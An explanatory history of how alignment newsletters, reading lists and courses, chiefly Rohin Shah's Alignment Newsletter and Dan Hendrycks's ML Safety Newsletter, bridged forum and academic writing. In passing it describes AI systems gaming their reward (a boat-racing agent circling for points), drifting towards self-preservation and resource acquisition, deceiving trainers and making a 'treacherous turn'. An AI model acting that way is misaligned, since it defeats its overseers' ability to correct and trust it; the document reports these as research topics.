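# Newsletters, reading lists and courses that carried AI alignment writing from forums to academic readers

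## Two literatures on AI alignment and the guides written between them

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, calls a system aligned when its behaviour fits the values of whoever it is meant to serve, which could be one person, an institution or all of humanity. The first difficulty is writing those values down. Whoever trains a system has to give it an objective, usually a score to maximise, and the score tends to leave out things the trainer cares about. In a simple case that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, a program got more points in a boat-racing game by going in circles and hitting the same targets than by racing. A second difficulty, which Taylor et al. (2016) take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a sufficiently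 capable system will prefer to stay in operation and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. This is why many people in the field worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Two bodies of writing deal with AI alignment. One consists of papers, which researchers publish at conferences, in journals or on preprint servers (public archives that take papers before review). The other consists of posts on web forums, above all LessWrong, where anyone can post, and the Alignment Forum, a linked site that admits only selected members. Much early alignment research first appeared in forum posts, without review by a journal or conference, and academics had trouble finding and judging it. From about 2016 a few people therefore began to write guides to existing work, in the form of newsletters, reading lists and courses.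 These people are curators, who select, summarise or order what others have written.

### Why the research split

Alignment writing formed a separate literature partly because researchers built their own place to discuss it. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the Alignment Forum superseded the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The new site opened as a beta on 10 July 2018 and launched under its present name on 29 October 2018. Its founders wanted a hub where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join the field. The older site was named after agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, which is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Such work probably never fitted well at machine-learning conferences.

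Habit and incentives seem to explain the gap between the two literatures better than subject matter does. In *Publish or Perish* (2023), David Krueger, who ran a machine-learning lab at Cambridge, described several conversations in which he had urged safety researchers outside academia to write up their work for machine-learning venues. They answered first that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, then that they did not know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time or the wish to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs". He added, cynically by his own account, that staying unpublished protects researchers because outsiders have to ask them about their work and nobody more skilled shows that it is wrong.

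Several commenters disputed this. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while journals often charge for access. Another, who divides the week between alignment and neuroscience, commented on *Publish or Perish* to defend writing no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work. This commenter argued that getting results into a conference would cut some people's useful research by half or more, and that researchers already employed in computer science departments can bring the good ideas into academia. A commenter on the other side called publication a public good because the author bears the burden while other people get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own gains will publish too little.

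The underlying disagreement is about who should turn forum research into academic papers. Krueger wanted authors to do it themselves. One commenter on his post wondered whether someone could do this as a job for the best research, since a practised person would need less effort than each author learning how. Nobody in that exchange was talking about newsletters or courses, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a curator who learns to read both literatures saves many readers from having to do so.

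Time pressure has a similar effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most machine-learning researchers have themselves abandoned slow journals for preprint servers. But writing a paper still takes time, which deters people who expect human-level AI soon.

The two literatures can still look almost separate from the academic side. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of the philosophical positions in influential alignment papers, uses four "canonical" seed papers, which the researchers chose using their own judgement and Google Scholar counts of more than 1,000 citations. All four are about training AI systems with human feedback or about language models as assistants, and none is a forum post. The method makes this result likely, because forum posts rarely collect citations that Google Scholar counts, however much they influence people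 in the field. The selection is therefore better evidence of where academics look for alignment work than of where the ideas came from.

### What an academic reader misses in a forum post

Academics can easily read a forum post for free, but they may have no way to tell where it fits in the field. A conference paper has an abstract that lets readers decide within a minute whether to continue, and a related-work section that describes earlier research. Its acceptance also means that a few specialists have reviewed and approved it. Some forum authors include a summary and a literature review, but no editor requires them to.

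Vocabulary is a worse obstacle, even in posts meant to help. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) surveys the field for forum readers. One entry, on a plan to prevent AI systems from deceiving their trainers, explains that a "myopic" system cares only about the present step and so has no incentive to deceive, since the benefits of deception come later. A newcomer can follow this, but the entry then describes such a system as one that returns "the action that your model of HCH would return", without explaining HCH. HCH is the researcher Paul Christiano's name for an imagined process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies. The survey also mentions a "sharp left turn" and a "godzilla problem" without explaining them. Regular readers of the forum know these phrases or know which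 post to look up.

The same survey includes a frank opinion on most entries. Its comment on one company's attempt to understand the inner workings of neural networks is "I have no idea how good the actual research is." This candour has some use, but it does not replace a reviewer who has checked the method.

Comments under a post could in principle do the checking. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a discussion of how the forums might set up their own review process, one participant predicted, without much confidence, that it would go badly because forum comments seldom engage with details and the typical commenter knows too little machine learning to judge those of a machine-learning paper. Similarly, a commenter under Krueger's post who writes for both kinds of outlet said that much of what forum authors count as progress would quickly fail peer review because it repeats work they had not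 heard of.

David Reber, commenting on a forum thread, argued that the difficulty is symmetric. He wrote that forum readers find academic papers hard to get into, that academics find "the mountain of blog-post-style work" just as hard, and that people who have learned to read either literature forget how hard it was to learn. Reber had heard academics who work on AI safety describe the forums as an echo chamber that nobody else reads. He suspected that each community took its own ignorance of the other as proof that the other was failing to explain itself. His evidence is anecdotal, but his suspicion would explain much of the mutual irritation in the exchange about publishing.

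Some forum work does reach the academic literature, but few authors will do the rewriting this takes for every post. One contributor to Krueger's thread had helped turn a forum post on Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it) into a preprint, and reported that it needed substantial rewriting and expansion.

### What each kind of guide decides for the reader

A newsletter's editor decides which new work deserves attention now. The Alignment Forum's *Newsletters* page defines newsletters as "collected summaries of recent events, posts, and academic papers", so a single publication covers both literatures. The page names Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter as the most prolific on LessWrong. Subscribers give up control over the selection but save the hours it would take to scan the forums and preprint servers themselves.

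The compiler of a reading list makes a slower judgement about what matters, and includes an item, even one that is ten years old, because they think someone entering the field should know it. A field can also be mapped without recommending anything. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview* collected alignment research in bulk and grouped it into clusters, as a baseline for comparison with the maps that Krakovna, Christiano and others had drawn by hand. Such a baseline gives little direct help to newcomers, who want someone to recommend a short list of things to read.

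A course contains a reading list, since its designer has to choose what matters, and adds an order that a reading list need not have. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a discussion course that began in Cambridge, shows how closely a course can direct reading. Week 1 opens with the question of what we mean by artificial general intelligence and how we might achieve it. It has three required readings and six optional ones. One of the required texts is an instalment of a longer work, and the list assigns only its first half, up to the start of a particular section. Course designers call the required texts core readings, and the group's discussion can assume that everyone has read them.

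### Two lists from 2016

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016) on 29 February 2016. She chose works "for relevance and/or brevity" and did not claim that the list was complete. She kept adding to it, and the surviving text includes works from 2017. The version on her own blog, *Introductory resources on AI safety research* (Krakovna, 2017), is dated 19 October 2017. The expanded list has 36 works and five pointers to larger collections.

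Krakovna sorted the opening part by reader. For a popular audience, she listed a *New York Times* article, an illustrated blog essay by Tim Urban and two institutional overviews. For "a more technical audience", she chose talks and interviews with Russell, a blog post by Scott Alexander, a short ebook, and her own essay arguing that people who doubt a sudden explosion of machine intelligence still have reason to think about safety. Eight technical overviews follow, including several research agendas and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She sorted the remaining 18 works, which are more specialised, by problem: how a system can learn what people value, how it games its reward, whether it lets people interrupt it, and how people can oversee it. One of them is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the oldest of the four papers that academics would call canonical in 2026.

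She never separated reviewed work from informal work. Paul Christiano's blog on AI control appears under "collections of technical works", beside the bibliographies of research institutes. An academic in 2016 or 2017 could learn from this placement that people in the field read the blog as research.

Most entries have a note of about a sentence, and some notes are more useful than others. The one on Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper gives its argument that advanced systems are likely to develop drives towards self-preservation and resource acquisition whatever their assigned goals. The one on *Logical Induction* describes "a computable algorithm for the logical induction problem", which helps only readers who already know the problem. Krakovna left out adversarial examples, interpretability, safe exploration and distributional shift (a change between the data a system trains on and the data it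 later meets) because she considered these areas less neglected, and she referred readers elsewhere for them. That was a sensible way to keep the list short, but it meant that the machine-learning researchers already working on those topics would not find their own subject on it.

Jan Leike, who later led safety work at OpenAI, wrote *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) in August 2016 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, with contributions and comments from Krueger, Krakovna and others. He addressed a different audience of undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning a degree, and of people from other disciplines who were thinking of moving into the field. Most of the page is therefore about subjects other than alignment. Leike treated machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning, deep learning, classical AI, game theory and philosophy as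 central, and complexity theory, formal logic and formal methods as more remote. He named textbooks down to the chapter (chapters 1–6 and 8 of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, for example), recommended plenty of exercises and treated video lectures as a supplement. He warned that deep learning textbooks would probably go out of date quickly.

Leike told students to acquire expertise in an established area first and to turn to safety in perhaps the last year or two of the PhD. He pointed them to four research agendas for problems to work on. Three of these are also on Krakovna's list, which has a Future of Life Institute survey on the subject of the fourth. He then listed 19 research groups, 15 of them at universities and academic institutes, and told readers to aim for the best conferences. Someone could learn the main arguments from Krakovna's list in a few weekends, while Leike's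 advice would take several years to follow, nearly all of them inside the academic system that Krueger's forum acquaintances saw no need to write for.

Neither list was enough to keep readers current. Krakovna asked them to tell her what was missing, and 80,000 Hours eventually recommended a more up-to-date bibliography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley instead of Leike's reading list.

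### Guides by date

- **February 2016:** Krakovna publishes her introductory resources.
- **August 2016:** Leike writes the 80,000 Hours syllabus.
- **April 2018:** Rohin Shah begins the Alignment Newsletter.
- **2021:** AGI Safety Fundamentals runs for the first time from Cambridge, with a curriculum by Richard Ngo.
- **September 2021:** Daniel del Castillo posts a list of safety courses, now indexed under the EA Forum's *AI safety resources and materials*.
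- **October 2021:** Dan Hendrycks begins the ML Safety Newsletter for machine-learning researchers.
- **August 2022:** BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that takes over AGI Safety Fundamentals, comes into being.
- **January 2023:** Vael Gates posts *Resources I send to AI researchers about AI safety*.
- **May 2023:** A list of AI safety newsletters appears on the EA Forum.
- **November 2023:** *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* appears on LessWrong.
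- **March 2024:** MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, issues a strategy curriculum; the EA Forum later lists a second version.
- **April 2024:** 80,000 Hours puts a notice above Leike's syllabus that points to newer guides.
- **December 2024:** Linda Linsefors updates *Lots of Links*, a reference page for looking up specific things in a field where, it warns, "everything is a bit of a mess".
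- **2025:** Nine contributors produce *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which heads the Alignment Forum's *Collections and Resources* page.

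## Choosing and summarising papers and posts: the Alignment Newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter started as a reading service for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. At a CHAI seminar, somebody proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Rohin Shah, a PhD student there, already had a system for finding papers and offered to do it for everyone. As he recalls in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he thought he could save his colleagues more time by adding a short summary of each item and saying when to read the whole thing. This took little extra work, since he was already summarising papers for his own notes.

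Shah kept the newsletter inside CHAI for a little under two months. By the fourth issue he could not summarise every link, so he sent some without a summary, and he began to sort the items into more categories. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient. He had delayed the public launch because he regarded people's willingness to try new things as a limited resource shared by all such projects, and he thought subscribers would have been much harder to win if several earlier alignment newsletters had already fizzled out. For the same reason, he committed to continuing for at least six months, provided other people still found the newsletter valuable. He could not identify any benefit from this commitment, but he still thought he had been right to make it.

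### How Shah put an issue together

Shah looked for material in other newsletters, on blogs, on Twitter and through Arxiv Sanity, a tool for sifting new preprints. Arxiv Sanity was his main source of academic work, but by April 2019 it had more or less stopped working for him, and he did not know why. Twitter had also got worse, showing him more and more attention-grabbing material unrelated to research. He asked readers for suggestions and considered summarising whatever academic papers interested him, recent or not. He reported no such trouble with forum posts, most of which appeared on two linked sites. The newsletter therefore probably covered the academic literature less completely than the forums.

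Shah told a commenter that he could decide fairly accurately in about five minutes whether to include a piece, but that reading and summarising took hours.

Shah entered the items he chose in a spreadsheet, and his own script built the email from it. The script also caught mistakes. For example, it stopped with an error if an item had an opinion but no summary. To refer to an earlier item, Shah could type a tag, and the script would find the entry and insert the link. He asked readers to think of him as the keeper of "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" who also happened to send out a list of the changes every week.

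The spreadsheet may have been more useful than the email to academics who wanted to look something up. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* recommends searching it before reading any new paper, and using its categories to start a literature review. Shah thought that searching it by concept helped most with non-academic ideas, since Google Scholar already covered the academic ones. He was 95 per cent confident that nobody else was building such a database. However, the spreadsheet included nothing from before 2018, and little on agent foundations, which Shah found hard to understand.

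One commenter saw significant value in an open, exhaustive database of safety research, but was unsure whether Shah was the best person to maintain it. Shah replied that a full-time researcher like him should probably do more research instead of summarising everything, so he would keep adding links without always writing summaries. He also expected that working on the newsletter full-time would roughly double its length, and that subscribers wouldn't read most of it. The newsletter was already, in his words, "a giant wall of text", at least until a redesign in March 2020.

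Categories and highlights helped people who did not want to read the whole newsletter. The categories separated alignment research from "Other progress in AI", a section Shah included because he thought alignment researchers needed a good picture of how machine learning was developing. The highlights appeared above the categories and were a few items that he thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful. Rosie Campbell, a colleague at CHAI, recommended the newsletter in *Ai Newsletters* (2018) and pointed readers who were short of time to the highlights.

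### What an entry contained

Every entry in the Alignment Newsletter, whether on a paper or a forum post, gave the title, the authors, the name of whoever wrote the summary, the summary and often a separate opinion. What seems to be issue 94 covers *Alignment as Translation*, a post by John Wentworth. Wentworth argues that as AI systems come closer to knowing everything, a shortage of good interfaces, meaning ways for people to specify what the system should do, will hold technology back. Another issue, apparently number 105, opens its highlights with David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, on the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. A contributor named Nicholas wrote that summary.

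Readers had to work out from phrases like "this post" and "this paper" whether anyone had reviewed a work, because the entry's heading did not show it. Krakovna had also mixed posts and papers in her 2016 list, but she chose works for newcomers, whereas Shah wrote for researchers who mostly knew which was which.

Shah set out his rules for summaries and opinions in issue 149, in 2021. He wrote summaries that the authors would agree with. He left out claims he thought were wrong unless they were central to the piece, in which case he usually recorded his disagreement in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both parts before publication, and they were generally happy apart from some specific corrections. These rules protect authors from misrepresentation, but people who rely on the summary see a slightly better version of the work than its authors wrote.

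Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. In his view, many papers and posts aim to impress more than to inform, and even honest authors are biased because people write up the ideas they already consider important. A researcher who had no part in the work can tell less involved readers how much it matters. For an academic new to the forums, the opinions partly made up for the lack of peer review, although they were one person's judgement, usually formed after a single reading.

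Shah later distinguished two kinds of summary, which he called advertisements and explanations. An advertisement states the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to open the original. An explanation also conveys the insight that produced the results, defines the jargon and gives examples, so that readers can learn what the piece teaches without opening it. The early newsletter consisted mainly of advertisements, which suited its purpose of telling CHAI researchers what to read. By 2021 Shah had moved towards explanations, and he sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject, such as a method for forecasting advanced AI from estimates of the computation that brains perform. He regretted not studying other newsletters before he started, because he might have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the beginning.

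A summary that advertises a paper or post works for a colleague who can follow the original, but an academic who does not know the forum's vocabulary may click the link and get no further. A summary that explains the piece is more useful to that reader, although it takes longer to write and leaves the reader dependent on Shah's understanding of the piece.

### Why the newsletter avoided strong criticism

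From the start, Shah decided not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He predicted that he would think better of about 90 per cent of the papers and research agendas that had made a bad impression on him if he talked to their authors. He thought this was because authors have intuitions about why their approach will work that they do not manage to put in writing. He also wanted to avoid alienating people, and he worried about information cascades, in which many researchers would share a belief only because the newsletter had printed it.

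Shah admitted that the policy had drawbacks. Someone who holds back part of what he believes is more likely to give a false impression by accident. Disagreement is also one of the main ways a field makes progress, though Shah thought it could take place elsewhere, for example on the Alignment Forum or in conversation. He suspected that the policy also lost him readers, because arguments are more fun to read than dry summaries. One commenter on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* thought the restraint sensible for a newsletter but said it gave him less reason to write in with a correction.

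Shah included opinions because authors overrate their own work and he wanted an outside view. He softened those opinions because he trusted his view of a piece more once he had spoken to the people who wrote it. These reasons are in some tension. The writers may well supply context that the text lacks, but they may also be persuasive in person. His 90 per cent estimate is compatible with either explanation.

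Shah put his strong critiques in the internal version, which went to people at CHAI, and the script removed them from the public one. So the academics with the fewest other ways to find out what the field thought of a piece received the milder version.

### A forum post and a robotics paper

Some issue titles mention one item from the academic literature and one from the forum. In Shah's (2018) index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter*, issue 102 is titled "Meta learning by GPT-3, and a list of full proposals for AI alignment", which pairs a large language model from OpenAI with the forum's alignment proposals. In issue 149, a forum post by Paul Christiano and a robotics paper appear one after the other, each with a summary and an opinion by Shah.

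Christiano's post *Low-stakes alignment* concerns the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which forum readers know well. For other readers, Shah defines outer alignment as "finding a good reward function" and inner alignment as "robustly optimizing that reward function". He then explains that the distinction is flawed because nobody has said how good the reward function has to be, or whether it must encourage good behaviour in every possible situation or only in those that come up in training.

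Christiano proposes simplifying the problem by assuming that no small number of the AI system's decisions matters much, and that only a large number together can change the world. Under this assumption, the trainers don't need to worry about unfamiliar situations, because they can keep collecting new data and retraining the system, and its mistakes in the meantime will not be catastrophic. Their main remaining problem is finding a good reward function. Shah says that the assumption is probably false in practice and that the aim is to solve an easier problem first. He adds that the system could cause a disaster even if the assumption held. For instance, it might have to get through a lot of bureaucracy before making any big change, and still cause harm if nobody in the bureaucracy understood what it was doing.

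Shah begins his summary of *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*, by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues, with a robot that passes a person on the right. Suppose its trainers want it to pass on the left, but can only nudge its path a little at a time. One of the paths in between runs straight into the person, so the nudges cannot move the robot from one side to the other. The paper's main claim is that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained system to a new task by many small adjustments, fails in the same way. Shah then roughly defines homotopy classes: two tasks are in different classes if there is no way to nudge the behaviour from one to the other without passing through something very bad. The paper's remedy is to train first in a simulation that does not penalise the crash, and then to bring the penalty back gradually.

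Shah translated the forum's vocabulary in one entry and the mathematics in the other, but he left most machine-learning terms unexplained. The entry on Christiano's post uses "no free lunch theorem" and "non-convex problems" without defining them. A philosopher or policy researcher would probably need those definitions, though a machine-learning researcher would not. For academic computer scientists, at least, the entry is easier to follow than the jargon-heavy forum survey of 2022.

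The entries differ more in how they treat evidence. The one on Christiano's post consists of an argument, which readers can check by thinking it through. The paper also includes several robotics experiments, which Shah covers in one sentence, saying that the method led to significantly faster fine-tuning than the alternatives. He does not describe the robots' tasks, name the alternatives or say how large the difference was, so readers have to open the paper to judge the evidence.

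Shah's entry in the same issue on Andrew Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a study of the game Hex, by contrast, consists largely of numerical results. For example, a player needs about twice the opponent's computing power to win two-thirds of the games, and each increase in board size multiplies the computing power needed for perfect play by seven.

In his opinion on Christiano's post, Shah compares its simplifying assumption with another, that the AI system is already trying to pursue the right reward. He prefers Christiano's because it is about the system's surroundings, and an assumption about the system itself makes it easier to build the answer into the assumption. In his opinion on the paper, he suggests that the obstacle might disappear in a large network that considers both left and right before choosing, because a small change could be enough to switch the choice.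 He thus shows alignment researchers why a robotics result might interest them and how it might fail to carry over to bigger systems. He does not referee either work, for example by checking the experiments or comparing the work with earlier literature.

Only two of the five pieces of research in issue 149 come with an opinion. Shah co-authored one of the other three, and in its summary he discloses this and gives no opinion. In 2019 he had already worried that nobody was providing a fresh perspective on his own work, and he saw no easy solution.

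### What an issue cost and who received it

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue in the first year. From autumn 2018 he had two volunteers: Richard Ngo, who later wrote the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, and Dan Hendrycks, who later began the ML Safety Newsletter. Together they added 2 to 5 hours per issue. They took over some of the summaries, but the newsletter also became more detailed, so Shah's own hours did not fall.

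Over the year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, which fits 52 issues at 15 hours each. He would have done roughly half of this reading and summarising anyway. The other 300 to 400 hours were about as much as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers and talks. At first the newsletter took 4 or 5 hours a week beyond the reading he would have done for his own benefit. By April 2019 it took 8 to 10, because he no longer wanted to read so many papers.

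About 450 people opened each issue in 2019, so these hours came to only two to three minutes of work per opened copy. An issue that saved each of those people five minutes of searching would have saved more time than it took to produce, although many people who open an email do not read it.

Much of the early growth came from a few recommendations. The initial announcement raised subscriptions from 2 to 141 within a week. In July 2018 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about his favourite newsletters, and 112 people joined that week. Another 36 joined in the week of Campbell's blog post. After that, Shah relied on word of mouth. He was unsure whether publicity would bring in readers who could follow a newsletter he described as technical and "insider-y".

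| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Subscribers clicking a link (calculated from the rates) | about 90–130 | about 100 |

Subscribers nearly tripled in two years, but the number who followed a link hardly changed (last row). Shah was not worried. He thought that longer explanations gave people less need to click, that fewer items gave them fewer chances to, and that some early subscribers had lost interest. If he was right about the explanations, many people were learning about alignment research from his summaries rather than from the originals.

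The figures also exclude everyone who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter. Xiaohu Zhu translated it into Mandarin, which Shah hoped would bring in AI researchers in China, and Robert Miles recorded an audio version. After 2021 the email list grew slowly, reaching just over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

Even in 2019, the newsletter had far more subscribers than the field had researchers. Shah estimated that if most researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. To explain the rest, a commenter used survey data from the effective altruism movement to estimate that about 1,000 people were considering a career in AI safety. Shah found this roughly plausible, though from his own experience he would have guessed 100 to 200.

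He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. According to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, four belonged to the existential risk community, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, three were students, three were people interested in AI and existential risk, and two worked with AI start-ups. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk. He could not easily find the other five.

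The six researchers are the best evidence that the newsletter reached academics outside the field. If the sample was typical, about a quarter of the list, or some 210 people, were like them. But the sample had only 25 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 390. Shah did not record whether the six worked at universities or in which disciplines, and subscribing does not mean they read the newsletter or followed up anything in it. Shah was most struck that he could hardly ever tell why people he did not already know had subscribed.

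He was surprised that outsiders found it useful, since he was writing for technical safety researchers and left a lot of jargon unexplained. The only explanation he found plausible was that he had overestimated how hard it was to follow. He also considered, but did not believe, that people enjoyed feeling part of an elite that understood the jargon. In the comments, a second-year college student laughed at this idea and admitted it might be true of them, but added that looking up the unfamiliar terms was building useful knowledge.

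### Taking on contributors

By the summer of 2019, Shah could no longer produce a full issue every week. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) said he had a backlog of more than 100 articles he would probably want to send out. More work was appearing, he was more optimistic about his other research, and he got less out of reading papers than he had at the start.

Another reason he gave for adding writers, besides time, was that they would bring in more points of view. As his own views developed, he had become worse at reading a post from its author's perspective. He thought he would now do worse at an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so well that its holders would take you for one of them.

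Applicants had to fill in a form and write a sample summary and opinion, which Shah expected to take one to four hours in total. He wanted people who were likely to write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month while he trained them. Specialists in subjects the newsletter seldom covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should), could commit to six months instead. He offered practice in analytical writing, a reason to read more about safety, perhaps some reputation and possibly money, though he had not yet arranged any.

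The newsletter soon had funding, and in September CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that everyone who helped could choose to be paid. The newsletter now had eight active summarisers, Georg Arndt had taken over publishing each issue, and the team had standardised its procedures.

For a while this worked as Shah had hoped. The newsletter went back to appearing weekly, he spent less time on it, and the new writers were easier to train than he had expected. But most of the six people he took on after the call wrote a fair number of good summaries and then gradually stopped contributing. By April 2021 the newsletter in theory had nine contributors besides Shah, but more than half had stopped writing and the rest wrote only occasionally, so he was again producing most of the content himself.

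Shah did not regard this as a failure. He had expected people to leave and could have recruited replacements, but he decided against it because he now wanted the newsletter to cover less and be about his own views. That may have been a sensible use of his time, but it undid the remedy he had proposed in 2019 for his difficulty seeing work as its authors did.

### From overview to personal selection

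In 2019 Shah worried about having too much to summarise. By 2021 more alignment research was coming out than ever, but each issue covered fewer articles. Shah explained that his views had settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. Until then he had found everything about the field confusing and changed his mind every few months. Now he had a framework and was investigating the details within it, and he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with it. He warned that the newsletter was no longer as good a source for an overview of the field, though he thought it was still pretty good.

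At first Shah tried to cover most of the good research in a few areas, especially reward learning, which studies how a system can work out what people want. As his interests widened, he could not keep up with every area and relied more on quick judgements about which papers would be exciting. He still tried to include nearly every good new paper or post directly about alignment, so he was selective mainly about work that was only relevant to it, including a great deal of ordinary machine learning. Shah said that other researchers would probably have chosen quite different articles, especially academic ones.

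He considered a piece "high quality" if it contained something conceptually new and decent evidence that the new thing was true, useful or worth considering. He would therefore usually leave out a replication unless he doubted the original result. As a result, subscribers could read about a new finding and never learn that someone else had confirmed it.

In April 2021 Shah asked readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He wrote that this would be a mistake even for someone who deferred to him completely, because he was often wrong about a piece's importance by his own standards, and his opinion of work that had left him lukewarm nearly always rose after he talked to the authors. An academic deciding whom to hire or which research to fund could easily have overlooked this warning, since the newsletter was one of the few places where alignment work appeared with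 a named researcher's opinion.

A place in the highlights was not a measure of a paper's quality. Shah gave the example of a paper with all the practical tricks for training systems on human feedback. Even if it were excellent and had a large effect on the world, he would probably not highlight it, because many alignment researchers did not work with such systems and so would not read it.

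## Presenting safety research to machine-learning researchers: the ML Safety Newsletter and its course

Shah wrote for people who already worked on alignment, but Dan Hendrycks, one of his first two volunteers, wanted to reach outsiders. In October 2021 he started the ML Safety Newsletter. He wrote in the first issue that it would cover empirical safety research and "be palatable to the broader machine learning research community", and he described it as part of a larger community-building effort. A research agenda from the same year and a course from 2022 were meant for the same audience.

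### What a palatable issue contained

The first issue opens with three papers. The first examines how well Vision Transformers, a kind of image-recognition network, handle unfamiliar pictures. A new method raised the network's accuracy on a set of cartoons, origami, paintings and toys from 33.0 to 44.8 per cent. The second paper introduces TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Larger models did so more often, and one with 6 billion parameters scored 17 per cent worse than one with 0.125 billion. The third paper studies systems that exploit a badly chosen objective in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic control, COVID response and blood-glucose control. Hendrycks then lists other recent papers in a line each and passes on a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, an American government agency that funds research.

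The issue has no forum posts and does not mention existential risk. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*, which Shah had summarised a few months earlier, reports no experiment and would probably not have been included.

Hendrycks gave figures, which Shah had not done for the robotics paper, so an academic could tell roughly how large an effect was without opening the original. He did not add separate opinions, although the summaries sometimes included a judgement. For example, Issue 8 of the ML Safety Newsletter covers a study in which people preferred a language model's consensus statements on political questions to those written by humans. According to the summary, the researchers don't seem to discuss whether the model's statements were simply more watered down.

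The material looked academic, but reviewers had not necessarily approved it. Hendrycks described papers in the first issue as submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, so he chose them before he could know whether reviewers would accept them, endorsing the kind of work they represented.

The selection became less strict in later issues. By issue 9, in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, was publishing the ML Safety Newsletter, and "accessible" had replaced "palatable". Nobody explained the change, and it may mean little, but "accessible" suggests a concern with what readers can follow rather than what they will put up with, and the contents had changed in the same direction. Issue 9 includes a conceptual paper arguing that natural selection will favour selfish and efficient AI systems over humans, who could lose control of their future. It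 also includes a philosophy journal's call for papers, with the remark that "ML safety also needs conceptual and ethical insights". Issue 10, which is on the EA Forum, has an overview of catastrophic risks from AI alongside its papers on attacks and honesty.

### Four headings for the field

The newsletter took its categories from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda whose four authors worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. The paper defines ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare, extreme events.

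Their case for starting early draws on engineering and doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. They cite an estimate that people make about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They blame the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, on shortcuts the company took to keep up with its competitors. They also argue that safety methods need time as well as expert review, citing a published proof of the four-colour theorem that stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

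| Heading | Problems it covers | Forum topics that end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare and extreme events; deliberate attacks | Systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations |
| Monitoring | Detecting anomalies; honest and well-calibrated outputs; hidden functions | Deception; the "treacherous turn", when a system behaves well until it can afford not to; parts of interpretability |
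| Alignment | Learning values; acting on them; gaming of proxies; clarifying values; unintended consequences | Outer and inner alignment; side effects; power-seeking |
| Systemic safety | Machine learning for cybersecurity and for better institutional decisions | Technical work that supports AI governance |

The headings correspond to a rule from risk analysis. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues treat risk as a product:

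risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does

Their example is a wet floor. A fan dries the floor faster (systemic safety), a warning sign keeps people off it (monitoring), and a young adult who slips will be hurt less than an elderly person (robustness). Alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous. Machine-learning researchers who had never thought of their work on image classifiers as safety research could find a factor in this product that their work reduces.

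"Alignment" also has a narrower meaning in this scheme. Forum readers use the word for the whole field, but here it is one of four headings. Someone who reads both literatures could easily misjudge how much a paper on "alignment" claims to cover.

Inner alignment is the hardest of the forum topics to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues approach it through a saying about organisations, that "intrasystem goals come first". A large system breaks its objective into smaller goals and creates parts to pursue them, and the whole system may end up pursuing those goals instead of the objective it was given. Hendrycks later explained that he and his co-authors had used systems theory here because they expected it to convince more people. A newcomer gets the idea in familiar language, but has to follow a numbered citation to learn that others discuss it at length under another name.

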